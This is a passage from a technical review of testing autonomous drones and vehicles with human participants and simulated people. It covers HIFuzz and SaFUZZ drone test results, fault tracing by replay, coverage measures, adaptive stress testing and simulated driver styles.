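The first of the method's two weaknesses is that its clusters depend on the measurements used to describe a run. In one automated run listed in the preprint, the proxy human ordered a hovering drone to land, but the drone ignored the order and completed its mission almost exactly as planned. Its altitude, duration and route looked like those of a healthy flight. The team selected this test for a human run and found a problem, but a similar run could easily have been grouped with the healthy ones and missed.

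The other weakness of clustering is that it finds varied runs, but variety does not reliably show which tests need a person. Within each cluster, testers could prioritize runs whose outcome depends on what the operator does next, such as those in which the drone starts to drift after a takeover.

The 19 problems in 29 runs can't be read as the drone's failure rate, because the selection favoured abnormal runs. The preprint had reported 31 human tests, with 16 problematic, 13 acceptable and 2 untestable. Leaving out the 2 untestable tests gives the 29 in the final paper, so three runs apparently changed from acceptable to problematic when the reviewers, who disagreed about many of the runs, looked at them again.

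### What went wrong in the human runs

Chambers and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types. Some runs had more than one, so the counts add up to more than 19.

| Problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| The onboard pilot ignored a human command | 7 |
| The operator lost track of what the drone was doing | 6 |
| The controller's sticks were in the wrong position | 5 |
| The operator changed mode at a bad moment | 4 |
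| The operator did not fly as the current mode required | 4 |
| The operator had not set the failsafes properly | 3 |
| The drone changed mode without alerting the operator | 3 |
| The controller offered a mode that operators should not use | 1 |

Many of these are faults in displays, controls or training. The ignored commands are the clearest gap in the decision logic. PX4 can leave offboard mode because a person flips a switch or because one of its own failsafes takes over, but the onboard pilot tracked only some of these changes. In some runs it kept sending commands, and the two layers fought over the drone. In others it gave up control but kept its queue of old commands. When it regained control it carried them out, and the drone jerked about. Either state machine could look correct on its own, because the missing transition was in the connection between them. (The team likens this tug-of-war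 to the one between pilots and MCAS on the 737 MAX.)

The kill switch, which stops the motors in an emergency, produced three different outcomes in three runs. One drone landed immediately, as the team wanted, another flew back to its launch point, and the third worked against its onboard pilot and crashed. An operator using the switch has no time to work out which outcome to expect.

In another run, the remote pilot followed a prompt to switch from offboard to stabilised mode mid-flight, with the geofence off. The simulated drone climbed to 377 metres and travelled more than 550 metres before the tester ordered it to land. The team attributes this to the drone's trajectory and momentum when the mode changed. But momentum alone can't explain the climb, since a drone would have to be rising at over 80 metres per second to coast up even 350 metres. The throttle was probably also set high enough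 to keep it climbing. PX4 did what stabilised mode requires, but nothing in the system detected that the drone was flying away with nobody in effective control.

The radio controller's design made such mistakes more likely. According to the preprint, position mode and stabilised mode were one click apart on the same switch. The pilot could also select offboard mode by hand, after which the drone stopped responding to the sticks.

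### The redesigned take-off and the other repairs

The main repair concerned the throttle. PX4 normally allows the motors to start only if the throttle is fully down. But if a pilot takes over in the air with the throttle down, the drone drops. The team had therefore told pilots to move the throttle to neutral during take-off. A pilot supervising several drones had to do this for each of them at the busiest moment of the flight, and often left a throttle slightly off neutral.

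The new routine enters offboard mode before starting the motors. PX4 then ignores the sticks, so the pilot can set the throttle to neutral at the beginning and no longer has to move it. The team also designed an alert for a throttle that is out of position after take-off.

For the other faults, the team proposed automatic failsafe checks before take-off, a better layout of the mode switches, and a monitor that detects a drone in uncontrolled flight. To fix the ignored commands, the team planned to make the onboard pilot track every failsafe and clear its old commands when it loses control. Most of this work had not been done when the final paper appeared.

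Chambers and colleagues appear to have completed one field test, with a second in preparation. They write that two tests entered the safety review and that they had flown only one, which confirmed a repair, but they later call the throttle repair "one of only two tests that have been mitigated" at level 3. According to the preprint, the new take-off passed its field test, but the team had postponed rerunning the seven related simulation tests. The successful flight shows that the new routine can work, but not that it fixes those seven failures.

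### The follow-ups of 2025 and 2026

Two HIFuzz authors have since moved towards more automation, contributing to *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), in which language models write test scenarios for drones and analyse the flight logs. Developers interviewed for the study found the scenarios realistic but said that current simulators could not run them directly.

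Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested the closer successor, SaFUZZ, on DroneResponse in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. SaFUZZ has no human runs in simulation. Software varies the operator's commands, their timing and the flying conditions, and a new oracle (the rule that decides whether a run passed) checks whether the drone did what the command required. For example, if the operator switches to position mode and the drone still completes its mission as planned, the run fails because the drone did not follow the command, although a rule that checked only for mission success would pass it.

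SaFUZZ made 11,160 runs in 248 hours. It reported 11 types of failure, of which eight were real and three came from errors in the oracle. One real fault was that the drone ignored a human takeover during take-off. The team repeated this test 20 times for each of three ranges of delay:

| Delay before the pilot switches to position mode | Runs in which the drone ignored the switch |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
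| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

Take-off began in stabilised mode and then moved to offboard mode, and the drone accepted the pilot's command only after that change.

The team ran SaFUZZ on a copy of the code from January 2024. In the 18 months after that date, the developers found only one of the eight faults by their usual methods, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. In that fault, which they fixed in July 2024, the drone ignored an order to land while it was hovering. It looks like the fault described in the HIFuzz preprint nine months before the fix, so the first campaign may have helped them find it.

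The team then tried to reproduce six of the failures on a real drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and offboard mode and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it. The other two failures both involved geofences, which the team suspects the simulator models badly. This also casts some doubt on HIFuzz, since one of its two scenarios was a geofence breach and its simulations ran the same flight controller, probably in a similar simulator.

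### Whether every level was needed

Chambers and colleagues conclude that all three levels of HIFuzz provide "critical support" for this kind of testing. The evidence for the automated level is good, because that level produced the abnormal runs from which the team selected most of the human tests, but the evidence for the human level is weaker.

Two members of the research team carried out all 29 human runs, one setting up and launching the missions and the other acting as remote pilot and following the prompts. A trained colleague who performs a prescribed action on cue does much the same job as the proxy human. The preprint accordingly reports that most human runs had the same results as the automated ones, with some differences caused by timing and switch positions. The equipment was also less realistic than the team had intended, because of limitations in the software that connected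 the radio controller to the simulator.

The team's main example of what automated runs cannot reveal is the throttle problem. Pilots almost always remembered to move the throttle but often put it in slightly the wrong place, which they attributed to the stress of supervising several drones. The team therefore redesigned the take-off instead of adding a reminder. The finding is valuable, but it came from field flights and conversations with pilots. The spring 2023 incident had already involved a throttle just above neutral. The simulated human runs did not recreate the workload that caused the mistake, because they used one drone and a pilot who knew what was coming.

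A mistake by the pilot is better evidence for the value of the human level. During one run, the pilot accidentally moved the direction stick, which was not part of the test. The team first meant to discard the result, but kept it because the drone behaved in ways that no earlier run had shown. More automated runs from the same list would not have found this, because the 160,524 configurations varied the throttle and left out the direction stick. A proxy human could also move the stick, though, once somebody had thought to include it. According to the preprint, the problem is unlikely with a real controller, whose direction stick springs back to the centre when released.

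Human runs can also show whether an operator understands what the drone is doing, and the team recorded six runs in which the operator did not. Because there was only one pilot, who came from the project, these runs can suggest where an alert might help but not how often other pilots would be confused. Participants can answer questions about their understanding in the phone app after each run, but the team had not yet done a proper study with it.

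Field flights are better justified, although mostly by evidence from outside the HIFuzz campaign. For months, DroneResponse had a take-off fault that appeared in about one real take-off in seven and never in the simulator. Conversely, in SaFUZZ's two geofence failures, the simulator produced faults that the real drone did not have.

### A comparison that would isolate the human contribution

In HIFuzz, moving from level 1 to level 2 changed several things at once. A person replaced the proxy human, a real controller replaced simulated commands, and four reviewers replaced the software that had labelled the results. A problem first found at level 2 could be due to any of these changes. A fairer comparison would run the same tests on four versions of the setup, all with the same simulator and drone software.

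| Who operates the drone | Who judges the run | What additional faults would show |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy human | The original automatic rule | Starting point for the comparison |
| Proxy human | Reviewers | The value of human inspection |
| Participant who follows prompts | The same reviewers | The value of human timing and slips |
| Participant who may respond freely after the first prompt | The same reviewers | The value of human judgement |

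Reviewers could find the ignored landing order by reading the log of an automated run, so it would count in favour of inspection. The accidental stick movement would first appear with a prompted participant. A pilot who doesn't realise that the drone is in stabilised mode might let go of the sticks and wait for it to hold its position. That mistake would probably appear only when participants are allowed to respond freely.

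The reviewers should not know whether a person or a proxy human operated the drone. The participants should be trained pilots from outside the project. The set of runs should include some chosen at random from those the software labelled normal, to show what the selection misses. Each automated test needs several repeats with delays that match human reaction times. Otherwise a half-second difference in timing could be mistaken for human insight.

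The final tally should count separate faults in the logic, since seven runs with ignored commands may share one cause. The automated side should also get extra runs to balance the time participants spend. SaFUZZ averaged 80 seconds per run, so 40 hours of computing would allow about 1,800 more. If people still found faults that those runs missed, the human level would be justified.

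## Tracing a surprising run to a fault and keeping it as a test

When a participant gets the system under test to behave oddly, the tester knows only that something went wrong between the sensors and the wheels. The tester has to find the decision behind the behavior to repair the fault, and also to count faults correctly, because several odd runs can share one cause.

### What to record

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses explain why testers need to see why an autonomous system chose an action as well as what it did. The system can combine inputs, memory and possible actions in too many ways for anyone to test them all, or even a representative sample.

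Sparrow and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that had recently killed a pedestrian at night. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid a collision. It might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or miscalculated the pedestrian's position. It might have predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because such detections were so often false alarms. Sparrow and colleagues stressed that they were speculating, since the investigation was still under way. An observer would have seen the same behaviour in all four cases, but each would need a different repair.

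To tell such cases apart, a decision log should contain the following for every cycle of the logic:

- the active state or branch, and the value of every guard, including the false ones
- every candidate action, with its score and the outcome the system predicted for it
- the participant's inputs, with the time of each input and the time it reached the system
- the positions and speeds that the system believed, next to the true ones from the simulator
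- the calculation time, and whether a fallback such as an emergency brake took over

Storing the rejected candidates takes little space, since a planner that scores 15 candidates ten times a second produces only 90,000 scores in a ten-minute session. Roboticlab's *Test Methods*, a textbook page on validating vehicles, also recommends recording how consistent the results are across similar runs.

Such a log requires decision logic that people can read. In an end-to-end system, a neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands, so there may be no guards or separate predictions to record. Testers can still replay such a system with altered inputs, but they will have much more trouble identifying the faulty part.

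Now suppose that a participant drives the oncoming car at the narrow gap. The delivery vehicle still switches between "wait" and "enter", but before entering it also compares the cost of going with the cost of waiting. An invented log of the encounter might look like this:

```
turn  driver's input     received  state  guard now true      go   wait  yields  action
 1    brake       0.0 s   0.1 s    wait   car stationary      3.8  8.0   0.97    enter
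 2    accelerate  1.0 s   1.1 s    enter  car moving closer    -    -     -      back out
 3    brake       2.0 s   2.1 s    wait   car stationary      3.8  8.0   0.97    enter
 4    accelerate  3.0 s   3.1 s    enter  car moving closer    -    -     -      back out
```

The "go" and "wait" columns show the cost of each option, and "yields" is the predicted chance that the driver will give way. All three figures are the same on turn 3 as on turn 1, even though the driver has just refused to give way.

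### Replaying the run with one change at a time

The tester first replays the participant's inputs unchanged. If the failure doesn't recur every time, it depends on timing or on randomness in the software, and each later comparison will need several repeats. The tester can then replay the inputs without the 0.1-second delay to check whether simulator lag caused the failure, and feed the simulator's true positions directly to the decision logic to check for perception errors. If the vehicle still goes back and forth, the fault is probably in the decision logic.

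The next step adapts delta debugging, a standard technique in which a programmer removes parts of a failing test's input and reruns the test to see which parts are necessary for the failure. At the narrow gap, the tester reverses one of the driver's inputs at a time. As before, either party needs two turns in a row to get through.

| Changed input | Result |
|---|---|
| Driver accelerates on turn 1 | The car gets through on turns 1 and 2 |
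| Driver brakes on turn 2 | The delivery vehicle gets through on turns 1 and 2 |
| Driver accelerates on turn 3 | The car gets through on turns 2 and 3 |
| Driver brakes on turn 4 | The delivery vehicle gets through on turns 3 and 4 |

Every change ends the standoff, so no single input caused it. The failure occurs only when the driver keeps alternating, so the tester has to look for the fault in how the vehicle responds to that pattern.

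The tester can also change the vehicle's decisions, but the recorded driver can't react to the changes, which is the main limit of replay. Suppose the tester makes the vehicle stay out of the gap on turn 3. The recorded car still moves forward on turn 4 and brakes on turn 5, because the real driver had seen the vehicle enter. In the replay, the car stops for no reason and the standoff appears to continue. A real driver who saw the vehicle standing still would have kept going and got through. The recording is reliable only until the system first departs from the original run, and for about as long afterwards as the person takes to react.

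With a similarly hesitant live driver, waiting on turn 1 would also have prevented the standoff. Trying to enter on that turn was the earliest decision that affected the outcome, but it was reasonable because the vehicle had no sign yet that this driver would not yield. Backing out on turn 2 was also right, since the car was coming. The first bad decision was the second attempt to enter, when the vehicle failed to account for what had happened a second earlier. So after finding which decisions affected the outcome, the tester also has to ask which were wrong given the information the vehicle had or should have kept.

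The search for a fault has to go backwards from the crash because the system's last decision may have been correct but too late. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simulated collision involving Apollo, an open-source driving system. Just before the crash, Apollo correctly decided to yield to another car, but it was already travelling at 39 kilometres per hour and was less than 14 metres away. To stop in 14 metres, it would have had to brake at 4.2 metres per second squared immediately, or at 6.8 after a half-second delay. The cause lay a few seconds earlier, when Apollo failed to predict that car's path and chose to overtake a different car at the junction.

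ACAV, the tool that made this analysis, cut the 17-second recording to the four relevant seconds. To measure its accuracy, Sun and colleagues planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. The tool correctly identified the cause in 96 per cent of the crashes triggered by prediction errors and 86 per cent of those triggered by planning errors. However, ACAV is designed to find the causes of crashes, and nobody crashes in the standoff at the narrow gap. The team also excluded crashes in which another car hit Apollo from behind. These are worth examining in runs with participants, because a vehicle that brakes for no visible reason can cause them.

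Few other tools exist. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) searched a decade of research and found only 15 papers on the subject. They explain that a single scenario may call each module hundreds or thousands of times, and that each output affects what the sensors detect next. A common debugging method, comparing the lines of code that run in passing and failing tests, works poorly here because the same lines run repeatedly, whether the system is behaving well or badly.

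*ROCAS* (2024) works much like single-change replay. It alters both the physical scene and the software's settings to find the object that triggered an accident and the setting that allowed it. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) aims to find the faulty code itself. It points out that planning is the main source of failures in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source system, and that the planning module is so large that tracing a fault to it isn't much help.

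### Six kinds of fault

Once the tester has found the bad decision, the log usually shows what kind of fault produced it.

| Fault | Sign in the log | Example at the narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing branch | No guard fits the situation, or one is true for the wrong reason | The car stops inside the gap, and the vehicle drives towards it because "car stationary" is true |
| Wrong priority | Two guards are true and the less urgent one wins | The vehicle backs away from the car and into a cyclist behind it |
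| No exit from a loop | The same states and values keep recurring | The vehicle enters and backs out indefinitely |
| Outdated commitment | An action continues after the reason for it has gone | The vehicle backs all the way out although the car stopped at once |
| Wrong predicted response | Predictions and actual responses differ over many runs | The model expects 97 per cent of drivers to yield, but only 80 per cent do |
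| Wrong score | Predictions are correct, but a worse option gets the better score | The vehicle counts waiting as 8 when the delay is really worth 3 |

The fault in the recorded standoff is a loop without an exit. The model's prediction may also be wrong, but one run cannot prove that, because 3 drivers in 100 would not yield even if the model were correct. The log does show that, immediately after the driver refused to yield, the model put the chance of that same driver yielding at 97 per cent.

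Sparrow and colleagues call a system's picture of the world incorrect if it contradicts the facts, and incomplete if it leaves out something the system needs for a good decision. The delivery vehicle has the car's position and speed right, but its picture is incomplete because it does not store that its last attempt failed, so better sensors would not help. The developers could make the vehicle remember a failed attempt and stay in "wait" until the car has passed or has stood still for ten seconds. Without the time limit, the vehicle and the driver would both keep waiting if the driver moved once and then decided to let the vehicle go.

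Testers should name faults by their cause, because the same symptom can have several. When grouping drone failures for HIFuzz, Chambers and colleagues dropped two proposed groups, "fly-away" and "failure to land", because these described what the drone did rather than the underlying problem.

Automatic labels need the same care. In 110 Apollo crashes without planted faults, ACAV identified the following causes, often several per crash:

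| Cause | Times found |
|---|---|
| Vehicle out of control, for example skidding | 103 |
| Unsafe speed or path | 67 |
| Wrong prediction of another car's path | 51 |
| Wrong prediction of which cars mattered most | 26 |
| Bad choice of manoeuvre | 17 |

The tool found at least one cause in about 103 of the 110 crashes, the same number as in the top row. It may have attached the "out of control" label to every crash it could explain. If so, the label does little to help distinguish one crash from another.

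### Deciding whether a run failed

A vehicle that goes back and forth forever has plainly failed, but many runs are harder to judge, and whether the vehicle crashed is a poor guide. Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) note in *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* that a car can drive badly without crashing, or make the best possible decision and still crash. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists one remedy, which is to count only avoidable collisions.

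Comparing the system with a human driver works only while the two face the same situation. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into recordings of real drives, so the original driver's path is no longer a valid answer. It instead measures whether the planner's path runs into the hazard, how much clearance the path leaves, whether the planner takes avoiding action, and how its behaviour differs from the run without the hazard. A participant who does something new creates the same problem, so testers can use similar measures.

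The HIFuzz team compared each drone flight with a "blueprint", the log of an ideal flight. For every point in the blueprint, a program found the nearest point of the actual flight, then recorded the largest of these distances. The team also checked the flight's duration, because the distance check detects a drone that strays but not one that shuttles back and forth along the right route. Neither check would catch the drone that ignored an order to land.

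For this reason the team also relied on four reviewers, who marked each of the 29 human runs as acceptable or problematic. They all agreed on 17 runs, nine problematic and eight acceptable. Four people tossing coins would all agree on only about one run in eight, so the reviewers clearly shared a standard, but they still had to discuss the other 12. They judged ten of those problematic.

One of the three kill-switch runs shows why the decisions were difficult. Nothing bad happened when the drone flew back to its launch point, but the team marked the run as problematic because they had expected the drone to land. Reviewers who agree on what happened will still disagree about this run if one asks whether anyone was in danger and the other asks whether the drone obeyed. Testers can avoid some of these disputes by asking the two questions separately and recording each reviewer's answers before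 discussion.

For the narrow gap, the tester could set three conditions before the first run: nobody collides, somebody gets through within 20 seconds, and the vehicle never repeats a failed attempt unless something has changed. The vehicle can meet all three whether it goes first or second. Runs with two human drivers would show whether 20 seconds is a fair limit.

### What coverage figures measure

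After a repair, testers need to know how much of the logic their runs have exercised. Branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one run has taken. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter because it requires the tests to show that each condition in a guard can change the guard's result while the other conditions stay the same.

Suppose the developers fix the missing branch in the table of faults by adding a condition to the guard for entering the gap. The vehicle may now enter if

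$$(\text{car stationary} \;\text{OR}\; \text{car gone}) \;\text{AND}\; \text{gap clear}$$

Two runs give full branch coverage, one in which the vehicle enters and one in which it stays out. MC/DC requires a pair of situations for each condition:

| Condition | Vehicle enters | Vehicle stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Car stationary | Car stands outside a clear gap | Car moves towards a clear gap |
| Car gone | Car has left, gap clear | Car moves towards a clear gap |
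| Gap clear | Car stands outside a clear gap | Car stands inside the gap |

The table covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three conditions. The scripts "always waits" and "always drives" produce three of those four. Neither script produces a car that stops inside the gap, so both would still pass if a programmer accidentally deleted "gap clear". A participant who gets nervous and stops halfway through would supply the missing case.

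MC/DC still checks each guard at a single moment. If a driver moves once and then yields, the vehicle enters, backs out and enters again. That run exercises every transition between the two states and ends successfully, even though the logic still allows the endless loop.

Coverage is an even weaker measure of whether the system ranks its options well. The rule "go if going scores higher than waiting" has full coverage once the vehicle has gone in one run and waited in another, even if the scores are badly wrong.

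Laurent and colleagues proposed weight coverage as a measure for this problem and tried it on a planner from an industrial partner. The planner picks the path with the lowest total cost, and six weights determine how much it penalises things like hard braking, sharp turns and speeding. A test covers a weight if changing that weight changes what the car does. The team multiplied each weight in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10, which gave 42 altered planners, and ran them all through ten scenarios.

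When any change in the car's path counted as coverage, the ten scenarios together covered all six weights, but only four weights changed how close the car came to other objects. The penalty for speeding affected the path in only one scenario, and only when the team removed the penalty. A scenario in which the car drove straight while another car passed in a different lane covered no weights, so the team recommended dropping it. The other road users in these tests followed fixed paths, and the team had not yet checked whether higher weight coverage leads to finding more faults.

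The same method works on the delivery vehicle's cost of going, which is 2 + 60 × 0.03 = 3.8. Doubling the penalty of 60 raises the cost to 5.6, still below the 8 for waiting, so the vehicle still goes. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises the cost to 20, and the vehicle waits. The test therefore covers this weight and also shows that the decision tolerates moderate errors in it. It can't show that 60 is the right penalty or that 97 per cent of drivers yield.

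### Keeping a human run after the repair

Developers normally keep a failing test and rerun it after every change to the code, in case the fault returns. A participant's drive is easy to record for this purpose, and CommonRoad-Game can export one as a scenario file. But a recorded participant is a scripted actor that can't respond to the repaired vehicle. When the repaired vehicle stays out of the gap on turn 3, the recorded car still stops halfway, as it did when the tester forced the vehicle to wait, so the test fails even though the repair works.

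| What the tester keeps | How it responds to the repaired system | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Repeats the original inputs | Reproducing the fault in the old version |
| Triggered script | Follows a few rules taken from the run | Checking for the known fault after every code change |
| Fitted reactive actor | Follows a model of how many participants behaved | Varying the delay and hesitation around the known fault |
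| Fresh participants | React to what they now see | Looking for problems that the repair has created |

For the standoff, a triggered script is probably the best choice. It could make the car brake two seconds after the vehicle starts to enter, and accelerate two seconds after detecting that the vehicle is standing still or backing out. This produces the endless loop with the old logic, whereas with the repaired logic the car drives through on turns 4 and 5. The tester should run the script on both versions, because a script that passes on the old one does not test for the fault.

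A fitted actor needs data from many runs. One participant's drive shows only one reaction time, so a model fitted to it would be little more than a script. New participants cost the most, but only they can respond to the repair itself. A driver who sees the vehicle give up after one attempt may learn to push forward every time, which would leave the vehicle waiting at every narrow street.

Another option is to store a description of the situation instead of anyone's exact movements. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated traffic. Its overtaking scenario specifies only that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves into the lane to the left, and ends up 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. The software generates many different drives from the description, and a monitor checks that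 each one fits it. The standoff could be described as "the car starts to move after the vehicle has entered the gap". If a later version of the vehicle never enters the gap while a car is waiting, the monitor would report that the situation did not occur, which is more accurate than a pass. The paper showed that the method generates suitable scenarios within minutes, but did not use it to preserve human runs.

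A US Air Force project reused human input to test a software teammate. *Quality Engineering in the Development of an Intelligent Agent* (Halverson, Caisse and colleagues, 2020) describes software that operates a remotely piloted aircraft and exchanges text messages with two human teammates. The missions last 40 minutes, and the messages can be numerous and unpredictable. The team scripted missions in which simulated teammates send real chat messages from an earlier study, so that two people aren't needed for every test. Each mission produces files that trace the software's actions, its representation of the situation and the events inside the program. Other scripts check these files against rules for good performance and against output from a known good run.

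Reusing the stored messages preserves odd wording and abbreviations that a programmer would be unlikely to invent. It is less suited to testing a conversation, because the people who wrote the messages were replying to what their pilot had just done. If a new version of the software asks a question that nobody asked in the earlier study, the stored messages contain no answer. The comparison with a good run is also limited, because it flags every difference and somebody has to separate the improvements from the faults. Halverson and colleagues do not report how many faults the method found.

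Sparrow and colleagues recommend archiving test data from earlier designs as well, partly because it may later be evidence that the system is dependable. But a collection of old tests becomes less informative as developers use it. Roboticlab warns that learning software can become over-adapted to a database of tests, and hand-written logic can too if developers adjust it until every stored run passes. Testers can guard against this by withholding some of the human runs from the developers and using them only to check finished repairs.

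## What simulated people can and cannot replace

Retesting a system with new participants is the most expensive option, so testers have good reason to ask whether software could play the people instead. A program can play a driver or an operator thousands of times a night, and testers can steer it towards situations likely to cause failures. It took a program to work out how to beat KataGo, and SaFUZZ found eight real faults in a drone system without people taking part in the simulation runs. In HIFuzz, most runs with a prompted person ended the same way as those with a proxy human. When a participant does something new, testers can add that behaviour to the software, so people should have less to contribute with each campaign.

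This argument combines three claims: that simulated people find more failures per hour than real people, that they find the same failures, and that the failures they find would also happen with real people. Suppose a search program finds 50 failures at the narrow gap overnight, and participants find six in a day. The program is faster, but if only one of the six is among the 50, testers who relied on it would miss the other five. And if 40 of the 50 require a driver who changes direction every half second, most of the program's failures will never happen on a street.

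### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that makes a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II. Each search works like this:

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them close together.
2. Every simulated second, the search program picks a number that determines what the pilots do next, such as turn or climb.
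3. The simulator reports how probable those actions are, according to a statistical model built from US radar data.
4. At the end of the run, the program receives a reward and uses it to choose which sequences to try next. It returns most often to the promising ones but keeps trying some that it has neglected.

The reward has two parts:

$$\text{reward} = \sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide} \\ -d & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

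Here *x*ₜ stands for the pilots' actions at second *t*, *p* for their probability, *R* for a fixed bonus and *d* for the distance at the closest approach. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a near-collision, the most probable one has the highest score. The −*d* term guides the program towards closer passes before it has found any near-collision.

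Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters and found a near-collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude while the first pilot was still reacting to a "climb" instruction. That pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft, and a later reversal could not separate them in time. For the other 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

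The usual alternative is to generate encounters at random. In nearly six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about one of every 5,700. This rate is not directly comparable with 18 in 100, because each search took 2,000 iterations, but it shows why testers want a better method than random generation. The search method is still current. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a paper on ship safety, cites the work on collision avoidance as a notable example.

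The searches used only simulated pilots, who obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The program could vary how they flew before an instruction, but not whether they followed it. It therefore could not have found a collision like the one at Überlingen, in which one crew descended when TCAS told them to climb. Lee and colleagues mention variable pilot responses as a possible extension. Adding a pilot who does the opposite would be easy, but the method also requires the probability of that response, which can come only from data on real pilots.

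At the narrow gap, the estimated probability of a standoff depends heavily on such figures. A search would soon find the standoff in which the driver alternates between waiting and moving. Suppose the model gives the driver a 50 per cent chance of waiting on the first turn and a 5 per cent chance of changing their mind on each later turn. The sequence wait, move, wait, move then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.05³, or 1 in 16,000, and the developers might decide to accept the risk. But if real drivers change their minds half the time when a vehicle keeps starting and stopping in front of them, the probability is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16.

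### Steering a learned traffic model

A search can also use simulated drivers that have learned from recorded traffic. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model called ProSim, whose drivers head for any position the tester specifies and react to other cars on the way. They tested a planner that had to move its car into the right-hand lane of a motorway. The planner assumed the one other car would stay in its lane at a constant speed.

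The search program chooses a destination for the other car, and ProSim drives there while the planner controls its own car. The program scores the run by how close the two cars came. From the scores so far, it estimates the likely result for every untried destination and how uncertain that estimate is. This technique is called Bayesian optimisation. The next destination is the one with the highest value of

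$$\mu + \kappa\sigma$$

where *μ* is the expected score (minus the closest distance in metres), *σ* is the uncertainty, and *κ* determines how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose the program expects one destination to bring the cars within 4 metres of each other, give or take 0.5, and another within 6 metres, give or take 3. If *κ* is 2, the values are −4 + 1 = −3 and −6 + 6 = 0. The program tries the second destination because it knows less about it and the result could be much worse.

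The baseline used the same simulator but spread destinations across the road without regard to earlier results. Each method had 75 runs from each starting position.

| Other car starts | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, guided search | Average closest distance, baseline | Average closest distance, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0% | 16% | 2.7 m | 1.9 m |
| Ahead and to the right | 12% | 35% | 3.0 m | 1.8 m |
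| Behind | 3% | 21% | 4.2 m | 2.0 m |

That makes about 54 collisions against 11 in the same number of runs. This is good evidence that guided software finds failures faster than unguided software, but the experiment included no human drivers for comparison.

The 54 collisions also come from far fewer than 54 faults. In the cases that Mondelli and colleagues describe, either the other car braked and the planner drove into it, or the other car overtook and moved into the planner's lane. Both contradict the planner's assumption that other cars keep a constant speed and stay in their lane, which a tester could have challenged after reading the specification. The search additionally identifies the particular positions and movements in which the assumption causes a crash.

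Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking, because it varies only where a driver wants to go. They also note that models trained on recorded traffic are poor at producing behaviour that is rare in the recordings.

### Simulated drivers with different styles

HDSim is meant to supply some of those missing drivers. In *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each background car a competent driving program and distort the program's view of the road. A language model turns a driving style into distortions. For an aggressive driver, cars ahead appear further away than they are, so the program follows them too closely. For a drunk driver, straight lane markings appear curved. Personality stays the same throughout a run, tiredness or drunkenness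 changes periodically, and distraction occurs at random. The preprint, *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), adds that the language model has 16 functions for altering the scene and 62 example scripts to learn from.

The team tested six driving systems in the simulator CARLA on ten routes, with 30 background cars and three runs per route. In the baseline traffic, the background cars had no particular driving style. InterFuser, the strongest of the six, scored a perfect 100 in this traffic. The table shows how far its score fell when all the background cars shared one style, and how well each style matched human driving.

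| Style of all 30 cars | Fall in InterFuser's score | Match with human driving (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 54.5% | 97.8 |
| Drunk | 52.3% | Not tested |
| Tired | 38.1% | 72.7 |
| Distracted | 35.4% | 45.0 |
| Cautious | 21.9% | 98.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, HDSim reveals 68 per cent more failures. The results tables contain no failure counts, but the largest fall in any system's score is 67.6 per cent, which is probably the source of the figure. A percentage fall in score does not equal the percentage rise in failures, because CARLA's standard scoring multiplies a route's score by 0.6 for each collision with another vehicle. A system that goes from one collision per route to three loses 64 per cent of its score, while its collisions rise by 200 per cent. HDSim clearly makes driving harder for the systems under test, but the 68 per cent figure does not show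 how many more failures a tester would find.

People helped check the simulation's realism but did not drive in it. Five drivers labelled 3,901 recorded journeys as aggressive, cautious, tired or distracted. The team trained classifiers on those labels and tested whether they assigned HDSim's drives to the intended styles. Agreement was very high for aggressive and cautious driving but poor for distracted driving, although distraction is one of the states that make people hard to predict. The labels are also partly guesses, because a car's path does not show whether its driver was tired.

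Li and colleagues also matched three of the simulated crashes to US accident reports and concluded that the failures were likely to occur in real traffic. The reports show that a distracted person can cause such a crash, but not whether, or how often, the tested system would fail in front of a real distracted driver. Streets where all 30 nearby drivers are aggressive or drunk are also rare. When the team mixed three driving styles, InterFuser's score fell by 36.9 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent when every driver was both aggressive and drunk.

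### Simulated operators

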